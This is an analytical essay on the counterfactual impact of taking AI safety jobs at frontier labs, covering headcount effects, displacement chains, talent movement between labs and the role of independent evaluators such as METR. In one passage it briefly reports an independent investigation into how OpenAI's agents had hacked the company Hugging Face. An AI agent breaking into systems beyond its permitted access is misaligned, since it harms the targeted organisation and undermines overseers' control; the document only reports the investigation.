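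Computing power limits what a team can do with more people. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It is hard to tell from outside how much of this reaches safety researchers. The fellowship's computing power costs nearly as much as its stipend, which gives some idea of what they need. If a safety team has a fixed computing allowance, one more researcher leaves less for everyone else. The headcount effect may then be 1 while the team gains much less than one person's worth of research.

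Some employers have the money and the work for another hire but not the permission to make one. John Teichman of MATS Research, an organisation that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. He found that the internal allocation of posts had stopped some larger organisations from growing when they clearly had the capacity. In the short term, these employers fit the fixed-posts model, because if an applicant declines an approved post, the team will offer it to the next person. The exception is a team that would lose the post if it stayed vacant too long. In that case, a candidate who accepts just before the deadline may save a post that another department would otherwise have taken.

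A hire's effect on the lab can differ from its effect on the lab's safety work. If the company has a strict limit on its total staff, a new safety researcher may take a place that would have gone to a sales engineer, so the safety team grows while the lab stays the same size.

A lab can also end up one person smaller when an outside candidate turns down a safety role, even if the safety team stays the same size. Teichman found that labs rely heavily on their existing engineers for the roles that turn safety research into working products, because those engineers already know the company's systems. The lab can fill such a role by moving an engineer across, but it may then struggle to replace that engineer.

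### Many applicants and still a shortage

AI safety training programmes reject most applicants. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* records 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 fellowship and 126 offers, an acceptance rate of 5.7%. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, while *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* describes rates below 5% as very common. Many people apply to several programmes, so there are fewer applicants than applications. Despite this selectivity, Zurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to complete research programmes in 2026, at least five times the number of safety staff that Olson counted at the four labs.

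Employers nevertheless complain that they can't find the people they need. The difference between junior and senior candidates explains most of this apparent contradiction. Teichman's interviewees described plenty of talented junior researchers and too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of the work suffers, so organisations look for people who need little supervision.

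A lab with four research leads, each able to supervise five junior researchers, has room for 20 juniors. If 200 good juniors applied, one more would make no difference to the size of the team. A fifth research lead would add one person and make room for five more juniors. The lab could therefore reject 180 capable juniors while still being desperate to hire research leads.

Supervision seems to take a lot of senior people's time. MATS planned to have 100 mentors for the 120 fellows in its summer 2026 programme, although mentors generally have other work too. Zurek reports that research managers are especially hard to find, even though they don't need to be outstanding researchers. Suitable people are also hard to find outside research. Vacancies for generalists, who run programmes or manage operations, often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's requirements.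 For senior operations posts, employers tend to find people with either experience or commitment to the mission, but not both.

Advertised vacancies show a similar pattern. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) looked at 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations in June 2026. Only 6%, about four roles, were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. The early-career share was similarly small among Anthropic's vacancies, most of which were not safety roles. The sample is small. Organisations also often fill senior posts through personal contacts without advertising them, so true demand may lean even further towards experienced people.

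Security is another area of unmet demand. Zurek cites an analysis in which nearly half of the AI lab positions on 80,000 Hours' job board required information security skills, and notes that very few programmes train people for this work. But labs can recruit security specialists from banks or software companies, so a shortage within the AI safety community does not mean they have nobody else to hire.

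The fellowships include examples of both fixed places and threshold hiring. MATS's mentors ranked 189 applicants as suitable for summer 2026, and MATS put the 63 who did not receive offers on a waiting list. If a fellow declined, someone on the list could probably take the place. But Zurek found that many other fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, despite having many applicants. Declining an offer from one of those could easily leave a place empty.

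A programme with hundreds of applicants may still leave places empty, partly because it's hard to recognise good researchers from an application. MATS (2026) found that the information in applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows in three successive cohorts. These figures probably understate how useful applications are, because mentors rated only the fellows MATS had admitted, after it had rejected the weakest candidates. Still, an organisation that can't provide much supervision may prefer to leave a place empty than make a risky hire.

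This is why Teichman's interviewees put so much weight on having worked with a candidate, or on a recommendation from someone they trusted. An able stranger may not be a substitute for a candidate the team already knows, even if both would do the job equally well. Anthropic's fellowship gives the company's researchers about six months to get to know possible recruits. Anthropic planned a pilot of 10 to 15 fellows, and more than 40% of the first cohort later joined full-time. A former fellow with an offer is therefore likely to have a higher headcount effect than their place in a general ranking of applicants would suggest.

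The evidence for a shortage of senior people comes from few sources, and Zurek points out that much of it originates with MATS and its staff. Employers who complain of a shortage may simply want better candidates than their pay attracts, though this is more plausible for a small charity than for a frontier lab. Demand may also change quickly, since Teichman's interviewees expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years as AI agents took over more of it. That would make an extra junior applicant even less likely to lead to an extra job.

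For a junior researcher with a typical record, a headcount effect of around 0.1 to 0.4 is a reasonable guess at a large lab. Many similar people are available, but a fast-growing team will sometimes make room for one more. For an experienced research lead, the immediate effect is probably above 0.7, but it would fall over time if the lab kept looking. If the lab would need a year to find another lead, and the person it hired would stay for three, the average effect over those three years is a third. Without that person, though, the lab would also have had less room that year for juniors they could have supervised.

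## What the displaced candidate does instead

When a lab would have filled a post anyway, the hire displaces another candidate, who then takes a different job or stays in the one they have. What that person does belongs to the difference between the two worlds just as much as the work at the lab. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* has a simple formula for this, in which Amy takes a job that Bob might otherwise have done:

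Amy's impact = impact of the job − the part that would have happened anyway + what Bob does once he is free

80,000 Hours often saw people make the subtraction and forget the addition.

80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination* (2016) gives an example from its own hiring. Several candidates for a research post worried that they would be replaceable and didn't join. The organisation hired Robert Wiblin, who was probably better than any of them, but he had been running the Centre for Effective Altruism. Someone from the Global Priorities Project moved half of his time to Wiblin's old role, and the project then had to look for a new executive director. If one of the earlier candidates had joined, the Centre and the project would both have avoided a disruptive transition.

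The example also shows that a runner-up may already be doing useful work. If a safety researcher accepts a lab's offer, the runner-up may stay in their current job and continue that work.

### Following the chain

In his 2012 thesis, Todd called this series of replacements the Iteration Effect. His "Sophisticated Analysis" adds up the effects of every step, where the Simple Analysis stops after one. St Jules (2020), in *Replaceability with differing priorities*, wrote the steps as a sum. Suppose the hire takes job 1 and displaces A, who takes job 2 and displaces B, who takes job 3 and displaces C:

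impact = (hire in job 1 − A in job 1) + (A in job 2 − B in job 2) + (B in job 3 − C in job 3) + …

The chain of displaced candidates ends when one of them takes a job that would otherwise have stayed empty, or stops doing relevant work. If everyone in the chain is equally good at every job, swapping one person for another changes nothing, and a chain that ends with an empty post being filled gives the hire an impact equal to the value of that post. Joining a famous lab may in effect add one person to a small non-profit three moves down the chain.

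Economists who study job matching have a similar model. *The lattice of worker-quasi-stable matchings* (2021) describes a "layoff chain", in which newly available workers approach the firms they most prefer among those that would take them, and the workers they displace do the same. The process ends in a stable matching, where no worker and firm would both prefer each other to what they have now. *Counting steps for re-stabilization in a labor matching market* (2024) studies the reverse case, a "vacancy chain" that starts when someone resigns, and interprets its length as the time that person waits for a better job. Delay matters for AI safety too, because if each move takes four months, a benefit four moves along arrives 16 months later.

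Todd also argued in his thesis that the consequences of a person's job, worked out this way, usually determine which career is ethically better. This makes the choice depend heavily on an estimate that is very hard to make.

### Christiano's view of the whole market

Few people could trace a real chain for more than a step or two. Christiano (2013) tried to avoid having to by working through a series of models, each, he hoped, less naive than the last.

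Christiano began with a person who looks only at what a job directly achieves. That person then realises that someone else would do the job, and counts only the salary, which they would spend differently from their substitute, and anything they would do differently at work. Next they allow for supply and demand. He thought the supply of labour was very elastic in most industries, so one more willing worker would add little to the work done and the salary would again matter most.

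The next model includes the displacement chain. Each move affects wages a little, and the combined effect of many moves is unpredictable. But overall, the economy has gained one worker, and if it uses labour roughly efficiently before and after, that worker has the same effect whichever job they chose. It is as if they were doing the most productive work that nobody else was doing yet. Christiano then changed "most productive" to "most rewarded", because governments and philanthropists also pay for work.

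Taken literally, this means that an engineer has the same long-run effect by joining a lab's safety team as by joining its capabilities team, because everyone else adjusts to the choice. Christiano's later models give a reason to doubt this. Workers have different skills, so an extra researcher adds research rather than labour in general. Someone with two skills can choose which to use, but if other people with both skills are undecided between the same jobs, one of them will move the other way and cancel the effect of the choice.

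Workers also differ in their values. A person who chooses a job partly on altruistic grounds slightly changes what the workforce as a whole is willing to do, and so which jobs get done. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 engineers could do either safety or capabilities work, and that 100 of them would choose safety even if it paid $50,000 a year less. With a 101st such person, labs can fill slightly more safety posts at that difference in pay, and have to pay slightly more to fill capabilities posts. The person's contribution is this small shift in the market, which may be quite different from what they see themselves achieving at work.

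Christiano wasn't sure that his later models were reasonable, and hoped that people who knew more economics would improve on them. The models work best over long periods and in large markets, where many people are undecided between the same jobs. He thought the reasoning didn't apply to someone whose values were so unusual that they took jobs nobody else would consider, unless people could trade with one another explicitly. The reasoning therefore probably describes general engineers at a lab better than it describes the few people who could lead a new line of alignment research.

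### Testing a simpler rule

*Impact above Replacement*, a post on the EA Forum, discusses whether a simple rule could replace a full analysis of the chain and compares four ways of measuring a person's impact.

- The naive view counts the person's direct impact.
- The single comparison view subtracts what the runner-up would have produced in the same job.
- The replacement view subtracts what someone only just good enough to enter the field would have produced in that job. It is based on a baseball statistic, Wins Above Replacement, which compares a player with the substitute the team would otherwise call up.
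- The God view compares everyone's total output with and without the person's choice. It requires perfect information, so it serves only as a benchmark.

Suppose a field has three jobs, and a person's output is their talent multiplied by 3 in the most important job, by 2 in the next and by 1 in the last. Four people have talents of 10, 8, 7 and 6. The three most talented take the jobs in order and produce 30 + 16 + 7 = 53. Without the most talented person, the second and third each move up a job, the fourth takes the last one, and the total is 24 + 14 + 6 = 44.

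The most talented person's true impact is therefore 9. The naive view gives 30, the single comparison gives 3 × (10 − 8) = 6, and the replacement view gives 3 × (10 − 6) = 12. The single comparison is too low because it counts only the first replacement, while the replacement view is too high because it applies the whole difference in talent to the most important job. The replacement view would be correct if the three jobs were equally important, as in the earlier example of a lab filling ten interchangeable posts.

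The post's simulation does the same with two larger fields. It draws people's talents and the importance of jobs from log-normal distributions, then gives the most talented people the most important jobs. People without a job produce nothing. It then picks a random jobholder from each field to represent "you" and records which field is the better choice under each view. It repeats this 10,000 times for each pair of fields. The table shows how often Field A is the better choice under each view.

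| Field A | Field B | Naive | Single comparison | Replacement | God view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, 100 jobs | 1,000 people, 100 jobs | 50% | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 more talented people, 100 jobs | 1,000 people, 100 jobs | 70% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 1,000 people, 100 jobs | 100 people, 10 jobs | 51% | 26% | 53% | 49% |
| 1,000 people, 100 jobs | 200 people, 100 jobs | 68% | 56% | 56% | 57% |

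In the third row, Field B is a tenth the size of Field A but has the same proportion of jobs to people, so each field should be the better choice about half the time. The large field comes out ahead 49% of the time under the God view and 53% under the replacement view, but only 26% under the single comparison. With fewer people in the small field, each person tends to be further ahead of the next, so the runner-up looks like a poor substitute. The gaps in the large field are smaller, but there are more of them down the chain. Someone who compares themselves only with the runner-up will therefore tend to overrate small fields such as AI safety, which is small compared with software engineering.

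Following the naive view means choosing Field A too often in the second and fourth rows. The post doesn't fully explain the fourth row, but the likely reason is that people who get jobs in a competitive field are better on average, and so are the people waiting to replace them. The naive view includes only the talent of those who have jobs.

These results only modestly support the replacement view. The table shows how often each view chooses Field A, not how often it agrees with the God view in the same run. In the third row, tossing a coin would do as well as the replacement view. The post gives only a 15% chance that people trying to do good with their careers would have noticeably more impact if they used the replacement view.

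The model also assumes that employers always identify the best candidates and fill every vacancy immediately, and that all problems are equally important. For a frontier lab, the more serious limitation is that every job in the model does some good and people who miss out produce nothing. A real runner-up might do equally valuable work elsewhere, or might do harm.

### Whose priorities the next job serves

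People in a chain may also disagree about what is valuable. St Jules argued that a displaced candidate will serve their own priorities, and that people further along the chain are likely to share fewer of the hire's priorities. The hire should therefore discount each step according to how much the hire cares about the work done there. If only 10% of a community shares the hire's top priority, the discount factor might fall to around 0.1 in a long chain that stays within the community.

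Suppose three steps in a chain produce benefits of 1, 2 and 5 units, and the hire values the work at those steps 100%, 60% and 20% as much as their own. The chain is then worth 1 + 1.2 + 1 = 3.2 units to the hire, instead of 8. The last step, where somebody fills an empty post, loses the most value, falling from 5 units to 1. St Jules concluded that this discounting favours earning to give and jobs that would otherwise stay empty, because most of the impact of those options comes at the first step. If the other applicants have very different priorities, it may even be better to leave the job to one of them.

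A commenter objected that a factor of 0.1 was too low, because someone who applies for the same job as you probably has a next-best option that you would also value. St Jules agreed that this might be true of the displaced candidate's next job, but said that the candidate might only displace someone else there and that later steps would still need a larger discount.

At a lab, the size of the discount probably depends on the role. Other finalists for an alignment post are likely to share the hire's worries about AI, so their next jobs may be valuable by the hire's standards. Finalists for a general engineering post may mostly want interesting, well-paid work, so displacing one of them probably adds no further benefit to AI safety.

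St Jules was mainly considering displaced candidates whose work the hire would value less. In AI, the hire may think a displaced candidate's next job is harmful, so the discount factor can be negative. Even two safety-minded people can disagree this strongly if one believes the safest course is for a careful lab to build the most powerful models and the other sees that as the main danger.

### Where a lab's runner-up might go

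Suppose a lab would fill an alignment post either way. The hire would do 10 units of good a year and the runner-up would do 9, so the simple comparison gives an impact of 1 unit a year. The table adds what the runner-up does next, again with invented numbers. The last column shows the result if the hire is fully replaceable, meaning the hire would also do 9 units.

| Runner-up's next job | Effect of that move | Hire's impact | Impact if fully replaceable |
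|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit that would have hired someone else | +1 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-profit that would have left the post empty | +7 | 8 | 7 |
| Government institute that might have left the post empty | +4.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Extra place on a rival's capabilities team | −4 | −3 | −4 |
| Work unrelated to AI | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At either non-profit, the runner-up does 7 units of good. One of them would otherwise have hired someone who would have done 6 and who now leaves the field, so the gain there is only 1. At the government institute, which tests AI models, the runner-up does 8 units. The institute would otherwise have had an even chance of finding nobody or hiring someone who did 7, so the average gain is (8 + 1) ÷ 2 = 4.5.

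The runner-up could realistically join the rival's capabilities team, because alignment and capabilities researchers need many of the same technical skills. In the table, the rival gains an extra person. If it would otherwise have hired someone equally able, the runner-up's move does no additional harm at the rival, and the overall effect depends on where that other person goes instead.

The runner-up might also find no useful work. In her 2020 conversation with Todd, Koehler imagined a world with only 100 opportunities to do great work. If the hire takes the last one, the person they displace has no great work left to do. Todd agreed that this would make the hire more replaceable, although the displaced person could still earn to give. Koehler's concern is most relevant to junior researchers, since training programmes already turn away many capable people. A displaced research lead would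 probably have several offers.

A candidate who doesn't know where the runner-up will go can average over the possibilities. If the probabilities, in the table's order, are 25%, 10%, 15%, 15% and 35%, the hire's average impact is about 2.0, twice what the simple comparison gives. If the chance of joining the rival's capabilities team doubles to 30% and the chance of leaving for unrelated work falls to 20%, the average is 1.4.

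The same calculation can include the headcount effect. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the lab would have left the post empty, in which case the hire adds all 10 units. With the original probabilities, the hire's average impact is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2.0 = 4.4. Leaving out the runner-up's next job would lower it to 3.7. In this example, whether the lab would fill the post matters more than where the runner-up goes.

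### When being replaceable still does good

A fully replaceable hire makes no difference to the lab's work but can still have a large impact by freeing someone else. In the table, this is worth 7 units if a like-minded runner-up fills a non-profit post that would have stayed empty. Todd made the same point to Koehler, arguing that the hire puts one more capable person to work on the problem whether or not they are replaceable. If someone else would definitely have done the job, that person is now available for other work, and if nobody else would have done it, the hire adds all of the job's impact.

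However, this leaves out the good the hire could do elsewhere. Suppose the hire's best alternative is the same non-profit post that the runner-up would take. The hire would do 10 units of good at the lab or 7 at the non-profit, and the runner-up would do 9 at the lab or 8 at the non-profit. If the hire accepts, the total is 10 + 8 = 18 units. If the hire declines, it is 9 + 7 = 16, so accepting is better. But if the runner-up would do only 4 units at the non-profit, accepting gives 10 + 4 = 14 and declining still gives 16, so the hire should decline despite being the better candidate for the lab.

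This is why 80,000 Hours recommends considering comparative advantage, meaning where each person is most useful relative to the others who could do the same jobs. It suggests asking hiring managers how a candidate's strengths compare with the other applicants'. Hiring managers may not know or be willing to discuss what the runner-up would do elsewhere, but they can often tell whether that person is likely to stay in the field.

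If the hire and the runner-up are equally good at the lab job and the outside job, it makes no difference which of them joins the lab. A fully replaceable hire does good by freeing the runner-up for other work only if that work adds more than the hire's best alternative would have.

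## How one hire affects later recruiting, rival labs and independent safety work

Someone who accepts a job at a frontier lab also affects people and organisations outside the hiring process. Former colleagues may follow them, a rival lab may lose the chance to hire them, and the organisation they leave has to manage without them. These effects are harder to estimate than the difference between the hire and the runner-up, and several can be harmful.

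### People who follow a hire

John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-structure prediction system AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed soon after. They may have moved because Jumper did, or all three may have had the same reasons to leave. DeepMind had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold team over the previous year, and 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have now left.

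Suppose each hire draws in an average of f further hires who would not otherwise have joined, and each of those draws in f more. One acceptance then leads to 1 + f + f² + … = 1/(1 − f) hires in total, or 1.25 if f is 0.2. But the lab might have filled those later posts anyway. With a headcount effect of 0.3, the extra 0.25 hires enlarge the lab by only 0.075 people.

A hire may have more influence by helping to choose colleagues. If a team fills ten posts over two years and a safety-minded interviewer changes the decision in two of them, a fifth of the new members are different people, though the team is no larger. Some of them will interview the next candidates, so the effect can last after the original hire has left. The interviewer could also make the team weaker or more uniform in its opinions by favouring people who agree with them over people who are better at the work.

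A respected safety researcher may also reassure engineers who would not work for a company they considered reckless, and some of those engineers will take capabilities roles. If a researcher does 10 units of good and their presence persuades an engineer to take a job that does 4 units of harm, the net benefit falls to 6. If the lab could easily have hired a similar engineer, most of that harm would have happened anyway.

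The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worried about giving this kind of reassurance when he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) sets out his disagreements with the company, partly so that readers would not take his move as a full endorsement. He also wrote that AI had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. Most hires don't have a readership like his, so outsiders will see only that another safety-minded person chose to join.

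Hiring another respected safety researcher probably helps recruiting less at a lab that already has many. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that analyses hiring data, estimates that candidates accept 95% of Anthropic's job offers. Another safety hire could persuade more people to apply but could hardly raise that acceptance rate. The first well-known safety researcher at xAI, which had only two or three safety staff in the count described earlier, might persuade far more people to apply, provided that the company opened posts for them.

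### What a rival loses

A lab that hires someone also keeps them from working for a rival. The rival's loss depends on p, the probability that the person would have joined it, and on how well it could have replaced them. Using the earlier formula, with h and r now describing the rival's headcount effect and its runner-up's relative output, the rival's expected loss as a share of the person's output is:

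p × (1 − r(1 − h))

For a general engineer, plausible values might be p = 0.3, r = 0.95 and h = 0.2, so the rival would lose about 7% of one person's work. For a rare expert with p = 0.6, r = 0.6 and h = 0.7, the rival would lose about half.

Nolan's article gives some basis for estimating p. Anthropic hired 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who had left DeepMind over the previous year, while Meta hired 21% and OpenAI 14%. If the people who chose Anthropic had instead gone elsewhere in the same proportions as the other leavers, 47% of them would have gone to Meta or OpenAI (35 ÷ 75). The true figure could be much lower, because some might have stayed at DeepMind.

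Hiring someone away from a rival lab can be good or bad, depending on what they would have done there. Losing a capabilities researcher slows a less careful lab down, while losing a safety researcher leaves its models less safe. In *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, Mark Xu argued that safety researchers should want Google DeepMind to have a strong safety department because it has the talent and computers to build the most capable models. A safety researcher who leaves such a department for a more careful lab may therefore do harm, even if they are more productive in the new job.

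If a rival can find an equally good substitute by paying a little more, it loses little work, and the extra expense is unlikely to slow it. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026) cites a reported offer by Meta of $250 million over four years to a single researcher. That is $62.5 million a year, or about 0.01% of the $650 billion that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were together expected to spend on AI in 2026. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, OpenAI has responded to recruiters with retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, more stock, and faster vesting, which lets new employees own their shares sooner.

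Strengthening a careful lab can also speed up the whole race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful lab is three months ahead of a less careful one. A new hire speeds it up by a week, and the rival responds by speeding up by half a week. The careful lab's lead grows by half a week, which it could use for safety testing. But both labs reach dangerous capabilities sooner, so governments and independent researchers have less time to prepare. The extra speed helps only if the lab would use its longer lead for safety and that half-week is worth more than the time everyone else loses.

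A lab might not use its lead this way. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. Carlsmith, who thought Anthropic did more good than harm overall, was still wary of any plan that relied on the company to make choices that would badly damage its business. If the careful lab is behind its rivals, a faster pace gives it no lead to use, although catching up may give it more influence over regulation and industry practice.

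People also carry ideas between labs. Geoffrey Irving, a former research lead on safety at OpenAI, joined DeepMind in 2019 and circulated a memo arguing for larger language models. DeepMind later put more resources into them, although OpenAI's success with GPT-3 probably influenced that decision more than the memo did. A researcher who moves for safety reasons can still bring knowledge that makes the new employer's models more capable.

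### Staff movement in 2025 and 2026

The best available figures describe all technical staff or all employees, not safety-minded ones. The table's retention figures come from SignalFire, which used LinkedIn profiles to calculate the share of employees still at a company two years after joining. The other figures come from an analysis by Zeki Data, which Nolan describes. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. Its hiring ratio for DeepMind is for the third quarter of 2026, and its other hiring ratios are for 2025.

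| Company | Still there after two years | Hires per departure | Yearly growth in technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 | – |

DeepMind's ratio has fallen considerably from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. But comparing these ratios between companies can mislead, because a fast-growing company hires many people for each one who leaves even if its staff are no more likely to stay. If a company's technical staff grows by a fraction g in a year and it makes R hires per departure, departures equal g/(R − 1) of its staff at the start of the year. If 2025 was a typical year for growth, about 7% of Anthropic's technical staff and 21% of OpenAI's leave in a year, a threefold difference, while Anthropic's ratio is nearly four times OpenAI's.

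SignalFire's retention figures are less sensitive to growth and show a gap of only two percentage points between Anthropic and DeepMind. But they cover 2023 and 2024, before many of the recent departures from DeepMind, and rely on people keeping their profiles up to date.

SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. Some of this imbalance probably reflects the companies' sizes. If one lab had five times as many engineers as another and everyone was equally likely to switch, five people would move to the smaller lab for every one who moved the other way. SignalFire said it expected some movement from DeepMind's larger, longer-serving team to a fashionable start-up.

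Money, morale and the work itself all seem to affect who leaves. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan about cash offers from rivals, frustration with Google's place in the AI race and the appeal of stock in companies that had not yet gone public. The departures also coincided with stricter rules on publishing research, but DeepMind was reorganising around its commercial models at the same time. These changes overlap too much to tell from the departures which mattered most.

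Anthropic's retention is similarly hard to explain. OODA Loop reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's largest offers in 2025 because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented colleagues, and that he said employees were staying anyway. They may have stayed because they believed in the company's mission, but they also had reason to expect their shares to rise in value.

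A lab's reputation for talent does not guarantee that it will keep its staff. The researcher Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines in July 2026, becoming the fourth co-founder to leave the AI start-up within a year. She was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on using AI to improve later AI systems (Axios, *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, 2026).

None of these figures measures how many people move because one person did. To estimate that, an economist could look for researchers who changed labs for unrelated reasons, such as a partner's new job, and compare what their close collaborators did next with what similar researchers elsewhere did. With a large enough sample, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of how many people follow a hire. A list of famous departures can't provide this estimate because it leaves out people who left without their colleagues following.

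### Safety work that other labs can use

A published method for detecting deception in models can help every developer, while a filter that stops one company's model from giving weapons advice protects only that company's product. This difference affects the value of a lab job and how it compares with independent work.

Suppose a lab accounts for a share w of the total risk from frontier AI, and the other labs get a fraction a of the benefit of a safety project done there. If we set the value of the project at 1 when every lab benefits fully, its actual value is:

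w + a(1 − w)

If a lab accounts for a quarter of the risk, a project that only it can use is worth 0.25, where 1 is the value of every lab getting the full benefit. If the other labs get half the benefit, the project is worth 0.625. An equally good project by an independent researcher is worth 0.5 if every lab gets half the benefit. In this example the independent researcher does twice as much good as someone working on internal safeguards, but less than a lab researcher who publishes.

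The boundary between the two kinds of work is not always clear. Critics of work on Anthropic's misuse safeguards point out that most misuse risk comes from other companies' models, which those safeguards don't cover. Supporters reply that Anthropic shares some of its methods and that competitors copy good practice, as one researcher recalled doing while at Google DeepMind. Methods developed to prevent misuse may also help control models that pursue their own goals.

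One person's work at an independent organization can affect several labs. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also helped to propose frontier safety policies, which set out how a company will manage severe risks from its models. Most major AI developers have since adopted one, though METR's influence on the policies is hard to separate from political pressure and the labs' own interest in avoiding stricter rules.

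But independent researchers depend on the labs for access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access but redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where redactions mattered. OpenAI redacted much less when two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at its offices investigating how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Pacifici, 2026) reproduces their statement that, apart from exceptions noted in their post, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

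A lab employee would probably have seen more of the evidence in both cases but could not have published it without permission. The fraction a in the formula therefore depends partly on the employer. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers and made it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in its products. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. Carlsmith negotiated his terms before joining Anthropic. He needs the company's approval to write about his work there, but can otherwise write freely about AI if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. A candidate who expects to do good mainly through published research also has reason to negotiate such terms before joining a lab.

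Published work also has more potential substitutes. If the hire had not developed a new testing method, the runner-up for the job might have, or someone at another lab or a university. If another team would have published an equivalent method six months later, the hire's counterfactual impact is the benefit of having it six months sooner, however many labs eventually use it. An internal safeguard benefits fewer people, but only someone at the company can build it.

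### The organisations that lose people

Most independent safety organisations are small. METR had 35 staff in August 2026, so losing one person would reduce its workforce by about 3%, compared with 0.03% for a lab of 3,000. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with METR's founder, Beth Barnes, reports that METR was offering salaries of up to $503,000 and still could not find enough people. Barnes said METR could raise the money to become many times larger, but a shortage of talent held it back.

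An organisation in that position may take a long time to replace someone. Suppose a researcher does 8 units of good a year at a non-profit and would do 10 at a lab. The lab could immediately hire someone else who would do 9, while the non-profit would need a year to find someone who would do 6. If the researcher moves, the lab gains 3 units over three years and the non-profit loses 12. If the lab would otherwise have left its post empty for those three years, it gains 30, and the move does 18 units more good than harm. This leaves out what the two substitutes would do elsewhere, but the lab may need to gain a lot to make up for even one slow replacement.

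When a professor leaves for a lab, the university can lose the training they would have given students as well as their research. Critics argue that the labs have weakened academic research on AI safety and governance by hiring idealistic people who might have accepted a university salary, and by convincing funders that the most exciting work happens inside companies. As academics, those hires could have advised governments or criticised the labs without risking their jobs. A single hire is responsible for only part of this loss, because one more person staying at a university would not bring the funders back.

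There is much less evidence about government institutes, because Zeki's analysis covers only companies and SignalFire's does not report institutes separately. The best-known moves have been out of the labs. A commenter on Xu's post pointed out that Paul Christiano went from OpenAI to a non-profit and then to the US AI Safety Institute, while Irving became chief scientist of its British counterpart after working at three AI labs. Barnes had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before founding METR. These examples show that a lab job need not end an independent career, but they include only people who left the labs, so they are little evidence of how many stayed.

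Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, hoping to show that independent checks on AI companies were possible. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reported that Josh Engels of Google DeepMind was also moving into independent safety research. If researchers leave independent organisations for a lab and later return to independent work with useful experience, those organisations may lose them for only a few years. But those years could be important if AI is advancing quickly.

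Lab employees can also donate to independent organisations. Anthropic has matched employees' donations of company stock, at three to one on up to half of their equity for early employees and one to one on up to a quarter for later staff. Donations help organisations that are short of funds more than one like METR that cannot find enough people. An organisation that relied on Anthropic employees for most of its income might also find it harder to recommend restrictions on Anthropic.

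### Whether Anthropic has too many of the safety researchers

Many of Anthropic's experienced safety researchers came from its rivals. An informal list, written from memory, names 30 people at Anthropic who had already worked in AI safety for several years. Twenty-one had worked on safety at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and nine had come from universities or non-profits. The list probably contains a few mistakes and is not a representative sample. Recruitment has continued since. Chang (2026) reported in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that a senior safety and policy executive would leave OpenAI in July 2026, after several former colleagues had already moved to Anthropic.

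Xu suspected that safety researchers chose Anthropic too often because its stronger safety culture made it a more pleasant place to work. He had heard that many joined without considering DeepMind, though he had no first-hand evidence. He thought the choice between working at a lab and working outside the labs probably mattered more than the choice of lab. Carlsmith listed risks of concentrating safety researchers at Anthropic, including groupthink, reluctance to criticise the company and too much dependence on it.

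The value of spreading researchers across labs depends on how much each additional researcher adds to a team. In the September 2025 count described earlier, Anthropic had about 40 technical safety researchers, DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. If every doubling of a team adds the same benefit, the value of one more researcher is inversely proportional to the team's size. If the labs are also equally important, a new researcher would add about 2.7 times as much at OpenAI, and 1.3 times as much at DeepMind, as at Anthropic.

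One commenter replied to Xu that strong researchers may make each other more productive. If a team's output is proportional to its size to the power of 1.2, one more researcher adds about a fifth more output at Anthropic than at OpenAI. The commenter also guessed that Anthropic gave its safety researchers more computing power than DeepMind did and would be easier to influence because it was smaller. Anthropic has grown much larger since, so its size is now a weaker argument for joining.

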